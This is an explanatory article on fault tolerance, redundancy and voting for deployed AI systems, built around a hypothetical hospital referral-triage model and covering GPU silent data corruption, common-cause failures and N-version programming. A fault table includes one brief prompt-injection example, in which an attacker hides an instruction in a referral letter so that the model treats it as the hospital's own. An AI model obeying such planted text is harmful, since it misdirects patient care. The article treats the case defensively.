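# Fault tolerance and redundant backup systems for AI deployments

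## What fault tolerance means for a deployed AI system

Fault tolerance is the ability of a system to keep working, or to stop without doing harm, when one of its parts fails. Engineers achieve it mainly through redundancy, which means giving a system more than one way to perform a function in case one fails. Airliners carry a second engine for this reason, and banks keep a second data centre. AI systems in daily use need the same kind of protection. They can also fail in a way that is rarer in engines, by promptly giving a wrong answer without reporting a problem.

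Suppose a hospital uses a language model to decide how soon a specialist should see each patient referred by a family doctor. The hospital's software takes the text of the referral letter, adds a written instruction (the prompt) and sends both over the internet to a hosted model, which runs on a provider's computers rather than the hospital's. The model returns one of five urgency levels, from "within a day" to "within a year", and the booking system puts the patient in the matching queue. No doctor reads the letter first unless the hospital arranges for it.

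The imaginary hospital has real precedents. NHS England's *Using intelligent automation to improve the triage and referral management pathway* reports that NHS Lothian in Scotland ran an automated sorter alongside its gastroenterologists from January 2019 and compared the two sets of decisions. A year later it let the program act on two low-risk groups of patients, while clinicians reviewed every automated referral. The program was an older kind of language processor, trained on 12,000 past letters. Few others got as far. *Systematic literature review and narrative synthesis* (Lim Fung, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) found ten studies of automated referral sorting published up to February 2024. Eight described prototypes, and one described a system in live use, which staff consulted voluntarily to correct human mistakes.

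Such a service can fail the hospital in different ways. The provider's computers may go down, leaving the letters to pile up unsorted. The service may be running, but the model reads a letter about a seventy-year-old with a new headache and an aching jaw, misses the signs of giant cell arteritis (an inflammation of the arteries that can destroy sight) and puts the patient in the twelve-month queue. Or the provider may install a new version of the model overnight, and from the next morning it places every letter about early inflammatory arthritis one level too low.

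The Monday outage is an omission failure, in which the system gives no answer or gives it too late to be useful. The misread letter and the bad update produce wrong-answer failures, in which an incorrect answer arrives on time, usually without any alarm. Unlike the misread letter, the bad update causes the same error for a whole class of patients until someone notices the pattern.

### From fault to failure

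Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. The standard definitions come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure is the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the actual or supposed cause of an error. A fault can lie dormant until some input activates it, and many errors never reach the user and so cause no failure.

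Suppose that training left the hospital's model poor at recognizing giant cell arteritis. This fault has no effect as long as the letters concern gout and worn knees. The letter about the aching jaw activates it, producing an error inside the model, where "routine" comes out as the most probable level. If the booking system acts on that answer, the patient waits and the service has failed. If a nurse glances at the letter and moves it up, the error doesn't affect the patient.

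When a component fails, its failure becomes a fault in whatever depends on it. A power cut is a fault for the provider, and the resulting outage is the provider's failure. For the hospital, that outage is an external fault, which its own service may or may not survive.

Faults in the hospital's service can start in at least six places.

| Origin | Fault | Error | What the hospital gets |
|---|---|---|---|
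| Chip | A voltage drop flips a bit in a processor | A wrong number in the model's calculation | Garbled text, or a plausible wrong level |
| Software | Two processes overwrite each other's work | Half the letter is missing from the request | A level based on half a letter |
| Model | Weak grasp of a rare disease | "Routine" comes out as most probable | A twelve-month wait for an urgent patient |
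| Data | A clinic adopts a letter template that the software misreads | The model sees no medication list | Levels too low for some patients |
| Provider | A data centre loses power | Requests sit in a queue that no machine serves | No answer |
| Provider | A new model version draws the line for "urgent" elsewhere | A shifted threshold for one group of letters | The same mistake, many times over |
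| Attacker | Someone hides an instruction in a letter | The model treats it as the hospital's instruction | A patient who jumps the queue |

A large model runs on many processors at once, so a fault in at least one of them is more likely. In *LLMs in Cloud*, a survey of hosted models, Noor, Rafee and colleagues (2026) describe bit flips that corrupt the arithmetic without triggering any hardware alarm. They add that invented facts reach the customer with the same success code as true ones.

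Ordinary software can produce the same effect. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes a bug found while testing a gateway, a program that passes requests on to several model providers. Two processes handling the same conversation each read its history, added a turn and wrote the history back, and the later write erased the earlier one. The model then answered from an incomplete record. Response times and error rates looked normal throughout, and Pandey and Singh noticed the problem only because a separate score for the coherence of the conversations had dropped. They call such failures silent, and crashes and outages loud. This distinction is close to the one between wrong-answer and omission failures, but an omission can also be silent, as when a letter drops out of a queue unnoticed. They also consider silent failures the most severe. That is a reasoned judgement drawn from five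 catalogued cases, two of them their own, and not a measurement of how often each kind occurs.

A hospital cannot rely on its staff to report an AI system's wrong answers. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant that went from a pilot with 28 physicians to 1,028 users across a European university hospital. The volume of feedback fell after the pilot. Yuksel thinks people stop reporting once a tool becomes routine, and that a hospital therefore needs automatic monitoring as well, though the drop could also mean that the assistant made fewer mistakes.

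Bad updates are a recognized cause of faults in theory, but few cases are well documented in practice. Avižienis and colleagues listed the introduction of a new software version among the causes of faults. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026), a study of bugs in software that connects models to tools, cites an earlier catalogue of failures in language-model applications that includes regressions after a version change. Pandey and Singh include a category for changes in model behaviour, such as when a provider switches customers to a smaller variant without telling them, but they found no case documented well enough to enter. This may be partly because customers cannot inspect the provider's systems to establish what changed.

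An attack also fits the chain. Avižienis and colleagues treat it as a malicious external fault that usually needs a vulnerability, a fault already inside the system, to do damage. In *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems*, Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026) likewise separate accidents from attacks by their origin and observe that the consequences often overlap.

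Much of the writing on AI uses the word "failure" for any link in the chain. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025), for instance, lists fifteen failure modes in three groups: the model's reasoning, its input and context, and the operation of the surrounding system. The list includes a model contradicting itself halfway through its reasoning. For the hospital, that is still only an error, and there may be time to catch it.

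### Answering, being right and doing no harm

The sorting service is available if it answers in time, correct if its answers are right, and safe if it causes patients no harm. Avižienis and colleagues define availability more strictly, as readiness for correct service. But operators mostly track uptime, response times and error rates, and the word has that narrower sense here.

In *Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals*, Roberts (2026) had 23 hosted models sort 20 invented letters into five urgency levels in July 2026, three times under each of two prompts. All 2,760 calls returned a usable level, so an uptime monitor would have shown a perfect record, but even the best models disagreed with a panel of four specialists on two of the 20 letters. Some strong models rated certain letters as less urgent than the panel did, an error that leaves a sick patient waiting. The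 ranking of the models means little, because one letter moves a score by five percentage points on a set this small.

What counts as a wrong answer is debatable. Before conferring, the four specialists agreed unanimously on the level for only half of the letters, and for eight letters the panel finally accepted either of two neighbouring levels. Some of the models' errors are therefore due more to the difficulty of the letters than to faults in the models.

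Models did worse on eye-clinic referrals. *Can large language models accurately triage oculoplastic referrals?* (Paris, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models that were current in May 2026 on 100 invented referral letters. Exact agreement with two surgeons ranged from 24 to 41 per cent, and the models recognised between 52 and 76 per cent of the urgent cases. The paper also reports that no model rated more than 8 per cent of the letters too low, but its percentages imply that 71 letters were urgent and that even the best model rated 17 of them non-urgent. The table may have swapped the figures for letters rated too low and too high. If so, the models mostly underestimated urgency, which is the more dangerous error, and the paper is wrong to describe them as cautious.

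To improve its service, the hospital could rent a second copy of the same model in another data centre. This would raise availability, but the letter about the aching jaw would still go into the twelve-month queue. The hospital could also write a better prompt. In Roberts's test, a longer prompt with examples for most of the levels brought the weaker models close to the strong ones. This would improve correctness but would not help in an outage like Monday's. Or the hospital could follow Roberts's advice and move every doubtful letter up one level of urgency. Agreement with the specialists may then fall while patients become safer, at least until the urgent queue grows so long that truly urgent patients have to wait.

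A hospital can trade availability for safety, two properties that Avižienis and colleagues say can conflict. If the software withholds every answer that looks doubtful, it answers fewer letters, but patients are safer provided that a doctor reads the letters it held back. The trade has a limit, because a letter that nobody sorts can also do harm. Whether it does depends on what happens around the model. Bloomfield and Rushby, who come to AI from the engineering of critical systems such as flight control, argue in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) that hazards lie in the environment, so nobody can judge a component's safety without knowing where it will work.

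### Tolerating faults and having fewer of them

Fault tolerance means avoiding failures while faults are present. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish it from fault prevention, which keeps faults out of a system, and fault removal, which finds and corrects them. Training a model on better data is fault prevention, while testing it on old letters and correcting the errors is fault removal. A deployed system also needs fault tolerance because these methods reduce the number of faults but can't eliminate them all. Nobody can test a system on every possible input, especially when the inputs are free-text letters, and training can't prevent a power outage at the provider.

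Bloomfield and Rushby describe a dependable system with four states: OK, error, safe failure and loss. Prevention makes moves from OK to error rarer. Tolerance is the attempt to return from error to OK without interrupting the service, for example by sending the letters to another model. If that fails, the system should be designed to end in a safe failure, such as a tray of unsorted letters on a doctor's desk, rather than a loss, which here means a patient who goes blind while waiting. In late 2024 Bloomfield and Rushby complained that the corporate and national AI safety frameworks they had examined ignored this kind of architecture and relied instead on weak tests, and on adjusting the model when the tests went badly.

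Robustness is a narrower concept. Avižienis and colleagues define it as dependability with respect to external faults. In machine learning, the term usually describes a model that still answers correctly when the input is odd, such as a misspelt drug name, a badly scanned page or a sentence written to mislead. Article 15 of the EU AI Act uses the term more broadly and counts backup plans as a means to robustness. A robust model can still be unreachable, and a service can be fault-tolerant even with a rather fragile model, as long as something catches the model's mistakes.

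### Which faults does the backup share?

The hospital could use any of four backups for its model. The first is an identical copy running on other machines. The second is a different model that does the same job but was trained differently by another developer. The third is a simpler program that applies fixed rules, such as treating every letter that mentions sudden loss of vision as urgent. The fourth is a person, in this case a specialist, who reads the letters as specialists did before.

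The backup can be a different model that the deployer runs itself. *Initial-Visit Specialty Triage in Rare Diseases Using Large Language Models* compared how well models chose the right department for patients with rare diseases. An open-weight model, which a hospital can download and run inside its own network, chose correctly in 69.6 per cent of cases, compared with 69.5 per cent for the proprietary GPT-5.1. Such a backup would keep working during an outage at the proprietary model's provider. The scores do not show whether the two models were wrong about the same patients.

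The main question about any backup is which faults it shares with the system it replaces. Avižienis and colleagues outline an answer for identical copies, which protect against physical faults, assuming hardware components fail independently, but not against design faults that the same input reliably triggers. Protecting against those design faults requires a backup with a separate design. The copy in another data centre therefore helps the hospital on Monday, but it misreads the letter about the jaw much as the original did. If the provider updates both systems on the same night, the copy also makes the arthritis error the next morning.

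CSIRO's *Homogeneous Redundancy*, a design pattern from Australia's national science agency, recommends running identical AI components and accepting a result only when they agree, as protection against a component that may decide badly. Identical language models do sometimes disagree, because their output involves chance, which is why Roberts put each letter to each model three times. Agreement between copies can therefore screen out an answer that changes from run to run, but not a mistake the model makes every time. The case for identical parts is much stronger for duplicated hardware, and CSIRO's own examples are mostly of this kind, such as the two chips in a Tesla computer and the spare braking and steering systems in a Waymo car.

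Separate designs also rest on the assumption that independently developed versions are unlikely to fail on the same inputs, as *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) states for software. Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that such diversity makes a system more reliable, but they warn that the size of the gain is very hard to establish and that nobody may simply assume the failures are independent. Even the specialist, who has the least in common with the model, works from the same letter, so if the family doctor forgot to mention the aching jaw, all four backups are likely to choose the wrong queue.

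## How much reliability a duplicate adds

An identical copy is the easiest backup for the hospital to add because it takes the same prompt, returns the same five levels and needs little new testing. How much reliability it adds depends on how the hospital connects the two copies and how often a single event stops both.

### Standby, voting and retrying

A standby is a copy that takes over when the original fails. A hot standby is already running in step with the original and can take over at once. A warm standby is partly ready. Its machines may be on and the model loaded, but it still has to fetch the queue of waiting letters. A cold standby starts from nothing. For a large language model, that means finding free processors and loading many gigabytes of weights (the numbers that training produced) before it can read its first letter. A hot standby causes the shortest interruption but costs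 about as much to run as the original. A cold standby may be enough for the hospital because most referral letters can wait an hour, but a model that steers a car needs a hot one.

A standby masks only omission failures, because a wrong level arrives on time and gives the software no reason to switch.

Voting can mask wrong answers as well. The hospital sends every letter to several copies at once and compares the levels they choose. If two copies disagree, at least one is wrong, but the software can't tell which, so it can only hold the letter for a doctor. A third copy can break the tie. If two copies choose "within a day" and the third chooses "within a year", the software books the early appointment, and the third copy's error doesn't affect the patient.

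Retrying is a form of redundancy in time, in which the software sends the letter to the same copy again. This needs no second machine and works well against brief faults, such as a dropped connection or a server that was busy for a few seconds. It doesn't help in an outage that outlasts the retries. It also needs a signal that something went wrong, such as an error message, so it doesn't help when the copy returns a wrong level without one.

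Some chip faults come and go, so a retry may or may not work. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, describe a training run at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, that engineers started ten times from the same saved state on the same machines. Defective hardware made the first two attempts go wrong. The next two ran smoothly, but four of the last six went wrong again at different points. A retry can still be enough when the fault passes quickly. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, introduced intermittent faults into the training of small models and found that recomputing the latest step after an alarm effectively limited the damage.

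### What copies add if they fail independently

Suppose each of two copies is down 1 per cent of the time, or about 88 hours a year. Engineers call this fraction the unavailability, q, so q = 0.01. If the copies fail independently, meaning that an outage of one doesn't make an outage of the other more likely, both are down for q² = 0.0001 of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. The formula also assumes that the backup takes over instantly and without fail, which real backups don't always do.

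Suppose three copies vote on an answer, and each is right with probability r. The majority is right if all three copies are right, with probability r³, or if exactly two are, with probability 3r²(1 − r). The sum is 3r² − 2r³. With r = 0.9 this gives 0.972, so voting cuts the error rate from 10 to 2.8 per cent. With r = 0.4 it gives 0.352, which is worse than a single copy.

Majority voting among three independent copies lowers reliability when each copy is right with probability r below one half. Compared with using the first copy alone, voting corrects a wrong answer when the first copy is wrong and the other two are right, which has probability (1 − r)r². It replaces a right answer with a wrong one when the first copy is right and the other two are wrong, which has probability r(1 − r)². The net change in reliability is the difference, r(1 − r)(2r − 1), which is positive when r is above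 one half and negative when r is below it.

The best model in the eye-clinic test by Paris and colleagues had a success rate of about 0.4, so that rate is realistic for a hard task. With more than two possible answers, however, copies that are wrong may disagree with each other. Suppose each copy is right 40 per cent of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the hospital's other four levels. Three independent copies would then have a majority for the right level on 35 per cent of letters and for a wrong level on 24 per cent. No two copies would agree on the rest, and a doctor could read those letters. The vote would get fewer letters right than a single copy, but it would assign far fewer wrong levels.

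In *Probabilistic Logics* (1956), John von Neumann analysed how majority voting can make a reliable machine from unreliable parts. Identical machines receive the same information, and a voter accepts the result that most of them give. He showed that repeated voting can keep a low error rate low, but raises an error rate that is already above one half. He also allowed for mistakes by the voter itself. In a long chain of votes, errors stay under control only if each voter errs less than one time in six, and voters that err 8 per cent of the time leave a final error rate of about 10 per cent. The hospital's voter would be a few lines of code that compare three levels. It should rarely err, but every level passes through it, so a bug there could produce a wrong result even when all three copies are correct.

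Voting also affects availability. The table assumes that each copy is down 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, and that working copies normally agree.

| Arrangement | If one copy is silent | If one copy is wrong | Time without an answer per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | No answer | The wrong level goes through | 88 hours |
| Two copies, either may answer | The other answers | The wrong level goes through if that copy is in use | 53 minutes |
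| Two copies that must agree | No answer | The letter goes to a doctor | 174 hours |
| Three copies, two must agree | The other two answer | The other two outvote it | 2.6 hours |

Two copies that must agree are unavailable about twice as much as a single copy, because an outage of either one stops both. The hospital could let the remaining copy answer alone during an outage, but then nothing would check its answers.

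### When one cause stops both copies

Von Neumann assumed independent errors to keep the problem simple, but called dependence between them "a good deal more realistic". The hospital's two copies could lose power together if they share a building. They could also receive the same faulty update, or both refuse requests because the hospital's account has expired. Rausand and Lundteigen warn in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that these common-cause failures can undo the effect of redundancy. They write that the nuclear industry led the study of such failures, and that the first guideline on modelling them came with the American *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975.

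The simplest model uses a common-cause factor, β, which is the fraction of a component's failures that also take down its backup. It splits the unavailability of each copy into a shared part, βq, and a part of its own, (1 − β)q. The pair is down when the shared cause strikes or when both copies happen to fail separately, so its unavailability is approximately

βq + ((1 − β)q)².

If each system is down 1% of the time (q = 0.01) and a tenth of that downtime comes from causes that take down both systems (β = 0.1), shared causes take both down for a fraction 0.001 of the time. Separate failures overlap for another 0.009² = 0.000081. The total is about 0.00108, or nine and a half hours a year, compared with 53 minutes if all failures were independent. The backup reduces downtime by a factor of about nine instead of a hundred, and shared causes account for more than nine tenths of the remaining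 downtime.

If the shared cause stops all three copies, adding a third lowers the total only to about 0.001, which saves about 40 minutes of downtime a year. Halving β to 0.05 with two copies would save more than four hours. In this model, adding copies can reduce downtime by at most a factor of 1/β compared with a single copy, which is ten when β is 0.1. The hospital should therefore spend its money on separating its two copies before it rents a third, for instance by running them in different buildings and updating them on different days.

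β is hard to determine. Engineers usually estimate it from records of past failures, which are scarce for software. The value of 0.1 is illustrative and was not measured on hosted models. The formula is still useful without a precise value, because the shared part is larger than the separate part once β exceeds roughly q.

### When a chip miscalculates

Identical copies work best against chip faults, because a circuit wearing out in one processor does not make the same circuit in another more likely to wear out on the same day. A second copy on another chip can therefore expose faults that would otherwise go unreported.

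The most troublesome of these faults cause silent data corruption, in which a chip computes a wrong result without reporting an error. Memory chips store a few redundant bits to correct a single flipped bit and detect two. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao point out that this protection does not cover errors made during a calculation.

In July 2025 Meta, which runs a very large fleet of AI chips, put the rate of silent data corruption at about one fault per thousand devices. The rate for random bit flips caused by radiation had been one per million. At Meta's rate, a provider with 10,000 chips would have about ten bad ones, and one bad chip can serve thousands of users before anyone finds it. Dimitris Gizopoulos of the University of Athens notes on the blog Computer Architecture Today that a figure of one in a thousand counts chips with a defect that can corrupt results, and that nobody knows how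 many wrong results those chips produce per day.

The error rate varies enormously from chip to chip. Zheng and colleagues examined 23 defective graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most large models) from ByteDance's fleet. When they repeated the computations that had revealed the defects, some GPUs got them wrong every time and others as rarely as once in a hundred million attempts. Tests before deployment caught only a quarter of the defects, and about 40 per cent appeared after roughly a year of use.

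Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated a data-centre GPU down to its individual logic gates in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*. They permanently fixed one point in the circuit at a time to 0 or 1 and ran 63 small test programs, using more than three million hours of simulator time. The simulation produced about 25,000 cases of silent corruption, and another 28,000 in which the chip raised an error or hung. Half of the corrupted values had become zero. Only 1 per cent had become infinite or "not a number", the values that software can most easily check for, so a simple check for them would miss nearly all the corruption.

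Many of these wrong numbers never change what the user reads. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped one bit in each run of three open-weight models on 13 tasks. Averaged over the models, accuracy fell by at most 4.25 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 5.01 points on tasks such as writing code. Faults in a model's early and middle layers did less harm than those in the last three or four, because later calculations smoothed out the disturbance. On multiple-choice questions, a fault mattered only if it struck before or during the first word of the answer, since that word was the answer. A model that returns one of five urgency levels without writing out its reasoning should behave similarly. Every test run contained a fault, so the loss across all the hospital's letters would be far smaller.

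A fault can also crash the program. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in the data of individual chip instructions while running six small models. With one fault, 21.7 per cent of runs crashed or produced different text, and with eight faults 85.6 per cent did. Most of these runs crashed, and crashes are omission failures that a retry or a standby can mask. The silent changes came mainly from flips in the exponent, the part of a number that sets its size. One such flip turned a value of about 0.2 into 6.8 × 10³⁷.

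Neither experiment is a good guide to how a worn-out chip behaves, because both mostly studied brief, single-bit faults in models of at most 8.5 billion weights. In the simulation by Tung and colleagues, where the faults were permanent, fewer than 40 per cent of the bit-flip corruptions involved a single bit, which suggests that real damage could be worse. But the exponent was the part least often affected, which suggests that the damage could be milder. Training, at least, tolerates many permanent faults. In *LLM-PRISM* (2026), 57 to 76 per cent of runs with such a fault produced a model indistinguishable from one trained without it.

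### Comparing copies, and cheaper checks

According to Tung and colleagues, detecting silent corruption with a second copy takes twice the original computation, and correcting it with three copies takes three times as much. The hospital might be able to do this for its few hundred letters a day. A provider with millions of users is unlikely to do it for every request, so engineers look for ways to compare copies less often or compare less each time.

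ByteDance compares copies of a model only after an alarm. Large training runs already spread many copies of the model over groups of GPUs. A program that Zheng and colleagues call SDCHunter gives two of these copies the same input and compares short fingerprints of their intermediate results, which adds about 3 per cent to the running time. If the fingerprints differ, engineers remove the suspect group and resume training on healthy machines. SDCHunter then repeats the faulty step on the removed group and on a healthy one, comparing their results layer by layer until it finds the first wrong number and the GPU that produced it. The method has dealt with 40 incidents. ByteDance's ordinary stress tests missed more than 60 per cent of defective GPUs, because many defects appear only with particular operations on particular values.

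Replay works only if healthy GPUs turn the same input into bit-for-bit identical output. Standard software doesn't guarantee this, because a GPU adds many numbers in parallel and the order of the additions affects the rounding. ByteDance kept the order constant and lost almost no speed. A provider that wanted to compare copies while serving users would need similar control, or it would have to distinguish harmless rounding differences from real faults. For models in use, Huang and colleagues suggest a smaller comparison, which is to generate the first word twice and check that the two match before continuing as usual.

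Checksums can detect faults without a second copy. A large model spends most of its computing time multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Suppose a chip multiplies the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the column (5, 6), which should give 17 and 39. The checksum method also adds the two rows to get (4, 6) and multiplies this extra row by the same column. The result, 56, should equal the sum of the other two results. If a fault turns the 39 into 49, the sums no longer match. For large matrices, multiplying one extra row takes far less computation than repeating the whole multiplication.

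Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference*, found that checksums slowed models answering prompts by about 6 to 13 per cent. They also tried a simpler test, based on the fact that the product of a row and a column can never exceed the product of their lengths. In the example, the row (3, 4) has length 5 and the column has length 7.81, so no correct result can exceed 39.05, and 49 must be wrong. A fault that turned 39 into 30 would pass this test but fail the checksum. This limitation mattered little in four ordinary models, where the simpler test caught 99 per cent as many faults as checksums did and slowed the models by less than 5 per cent. A mixture-of-experts model also has a router, which chooses the parts of the model that process each word, and a small numerical change there can alter the choice. In the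 router, the simpler test caught only 55 per cent as many faults as checksums did.

Checksums also miss small corruptions. Models use number formats with so few digits that the two sums differ slightly even on a healthy chip, so the check must tolerate small differences. Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, set the tolerance so that a healthy chip would cause about one false alarm per million multiplications. The check then caught 304 of 400 single bit flips in the exponent, or 76 per cent, which was below the 90 per cent target Khosla had set in advance. It caught none of 600 samples with flips in the lowest digits.

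Real defects have proved harder still to detect. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested checksums on 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn for corrupting data, and the checksums did not detect the corruption reliably. Khosla reports that they missed it on 14 of the 15 machines and, following Ma and colleagues, blames corruptions too small to distinguish from rounding. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao suspect instead that the faults lay outside the circuits that multiply matrices, where a checksum can't detect them. ByteDance's data give the second explanation some support because the first error appeared in a plain matrix multiplication on only about four of its 23 GPUs.

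Ma and colleagues conclude that repeating the calculation on another machine may be the best way to detect silent corruption. This need not double the cost, because one spare machine can check the others in turn. They mention that Google ran such checks on hot standbys, which would otherwise sit idle, while training its Gemini models. However, a fault can go unnoticed until the spare checks the faulty machine. Routine tests have the same weakness. One of Meta's tests covers its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days, so a chip that becomes faulty just after its test could corrupt answers for weeks. Meta also runs a quicker test alongside normal work, and this one covers the fleet in days.

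### Why copies repeat a model's mistakes

Comparing the outputs of two copies of a model exposes a bad chip because healthy copies produce identical outputs. But if the model makes a mistake every time, both copies make it and the comparison misses it. For such mistakes β, the fraction of failures that affect both copies, is close to 1, so a second copy adds almost no reliability.

If a model always gives the same answer to the same letter, three copies are right on exactly the same letters as one. When such a model is right on 90 per cent of letters, r is 1 for nine letters in ten and 0 for the tenth. Setting r = 0.9 in the voting formula makes three copies seem more reliable than one, because it treats an average over letters as the chance of being right on each letter.

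Randomness in the model's output only partly changes this. Suppose the model reads an awkward letter correctly in 70 per cent of attempts. A majority vote among three copies, or three attempts by one copy, raises this to 78 per cent. But if the model reads the letter about the jaw correctly in only 30 per cent of attempts, the same vote lowers the figure to 22 per cent, and the patient is more likely to wait a year than if the hospital had asked the model once.

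## Why separately written programs fail together

A copy of a program has the same design faults as the original, so a backup that protects against those faults needs different code. The most direct way to get different code is to have another team write the program.

### A backup with the same software

On 4 June 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its first flight. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the failure began in two units that measured the rocket's angle and movement. The units had identical hardware and software. One supplied the flight computer with data, and the other ran alongside it as a hot standby.

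Both units still ran a routine from the older Ariane 4 that was useful only before lift-off. It converted a number related to horizontal speed into a format that cannot hold anything above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the number didn't fit and the conversion raised an error. The specification required a unit to shut down after any such error. The standby shut down first, and the active unit followed 72 milliseconds later. The flight computer then treated the active unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

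The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board blamed a culture of preparing only for random hardware failures. If a chip in one unit had burnt out, shutting that unit down and switching to the other would have worked. On this flight, both units shut down as designed even though their hardware was working.

A separately written program in the standby might have saved the rocket. The original engineers had found seven variables that could cause this kind of error and protected four of them, so another team might well have protected the one that failed. But the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification. A second team would have worked from the same specification and might have made the same wrong assumption about the rocket's speed.

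### The argument for several versions

In 1978 Liming Chen and Algirdas Avižienis proposed N-version programming. Several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. All the versions then run on every input and vote on the output. The argument for it has four steps:

1. Any sizeable program contains design faults that testing misses.
2. Programs written by separate teams fail independently of each other.
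3. Two such programs therefore rarely fail on the same input.
4. A majority vote therefore corrects nearly all failures.

The argument for majority voting among separately written programs assumes that they fail independently. Suppose each program fails on one input in a thousand. If three programs fail independently, a majority of them will fail on about three inputs in a million. If they all fail on the same inputs, the rate stays at one in a thousand. Voting can still help when the failures partly overlap, but only independence justifies the figure of three in a million.

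If separately written programs failed independently, each could be less reliable than a single program would have to be, because voting would make up the difference. Knight and Leveson cite proposals to build systems this way in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Someone had suggested buying the versions by mail order from hobbyists. Real systems already used pairs of programs. The Airbus A310 compared two that controlled its flaps and slats, and Swedish railways ran two to control signals around Gothenburg, where the signals turned red if the programs disagreed.

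### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The programs read up to 100 radar points, checked 15 mostly geometric conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment, and all 27 then ran on the same million random inputs. A program failed a test if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a carefully checked reference program.

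Of the 27 separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment, six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently, with great statistical confidence.

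Students at both universities made the same mistakes without talking to each other. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This is harmless in exact arithmetic, but it gives different results near the borderline when a computer compares numbers to limited precision. More than one programmer forgot one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. That mistake made one program fail 37 times and another 231 times, including every time the first failed. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs.

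Most of the students had less than a year of work experience, and their programs were at most about 1,000 lines long. Inexperience doesn't fully explain the result, because the program by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several of the shared faults. Knight and Leveson wrote that the result might not extend to other programs, and that it showed only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it fails.

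Voting did improve reliability on average in their data. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that the possible groups of three voting programs were on average ten times as reliable as the single programs. But some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so the average is a poor guide to how reliable a particular project's three programs will be.

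### Some inputs are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why programs written by separate teams might fail together. Some inputs are harder than others, and this alone can make the programs fail on the same inputs, even if the teams share no code or textbook.

Suppose the hospital asks separate teams to write its simple backup program, which picks out urgent letters by fixed rules. Nine letters in ten are easy, and every team's program gets them right. The tenth describes an urgent symptom in roundabout words, such as "a curtain coming down over one eye", and 30 per cent of the programs that teams might write would miss it. A program chosen at random then fails on 3 per cent of all letters. If two programs failed independently, both would fail on 0.09 per cent of letters (0.03²). But all the failures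 fall on the hard letters, so both programs fail on 9 per cent of those (0.3²), which is 0.9 per cent of all letters and ten times the rate expected from independent failures.

The two programs in this example fail independently on any given letter, but nobody knows in advance which letter will arrive. If the first program fails, the letter must be a hard one, so the chance that the second also fails rises from 3 to 30 per cent.

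Eckhardt and Lee give the general rule. Call the difficulty of an input the proportion of all the programs that teams might write that would fail on it. The probability that two randomly chosen programs both fail on a random input is

(average difficulty)² + variance of the difficulty.

The first term is the probability of joint failure that independence predicts. The second, the variance, measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. In the example, the terms are 0.0009 and 0.0081. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications, and it is hard to think of a real task where this is true.

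The same reasoning shows when three voting programs help. The table keeps one hard letter in ten and varies how many programs miss it.

| Programs that miss a hard letter | One program fails | Vote fails, if independent | Vote fails, in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.03% | 0.28% |
| 30% | 3% | 0.26% | 2.2% |
| 60% | 6% | 1.0% | 6.5% |

In the last row, voting makes the service worse, even though a single program is right on 94 per cent of letters. Most programs get the hard letters wrong, so the majority vote on those letters is usually wrong too. An average failure rate below one half guarantees that voting helps only if the programs fail independently. If they don't, voting still helps as long as no input causes more than half of them to fail.

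Voting can still greatly reduce failures when hard inputs are rare and few programs fail on them. Eckhardt and Lee considered a case where a single program fails on two in 10,000 inputs and no input makes more than a tenth of the programs fail. Voting among five programs cut the failure rate about a hundredfold. Getting below one failure in a billion inputs took 17 programs, whereas five would be enough if the programs failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee had to assume these levels of difficulty because nobody had measured them.

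### Different methods on purpose

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the teams work in much the same way, so the same inputs are hard for each. Littlewood and Miller dropped that assumption in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). If a project makes its teams use different methods, an input that is hard with one method may be easy with the other. The covariance between the two difficulties, which can be negative, then replaces the variance in the formula.

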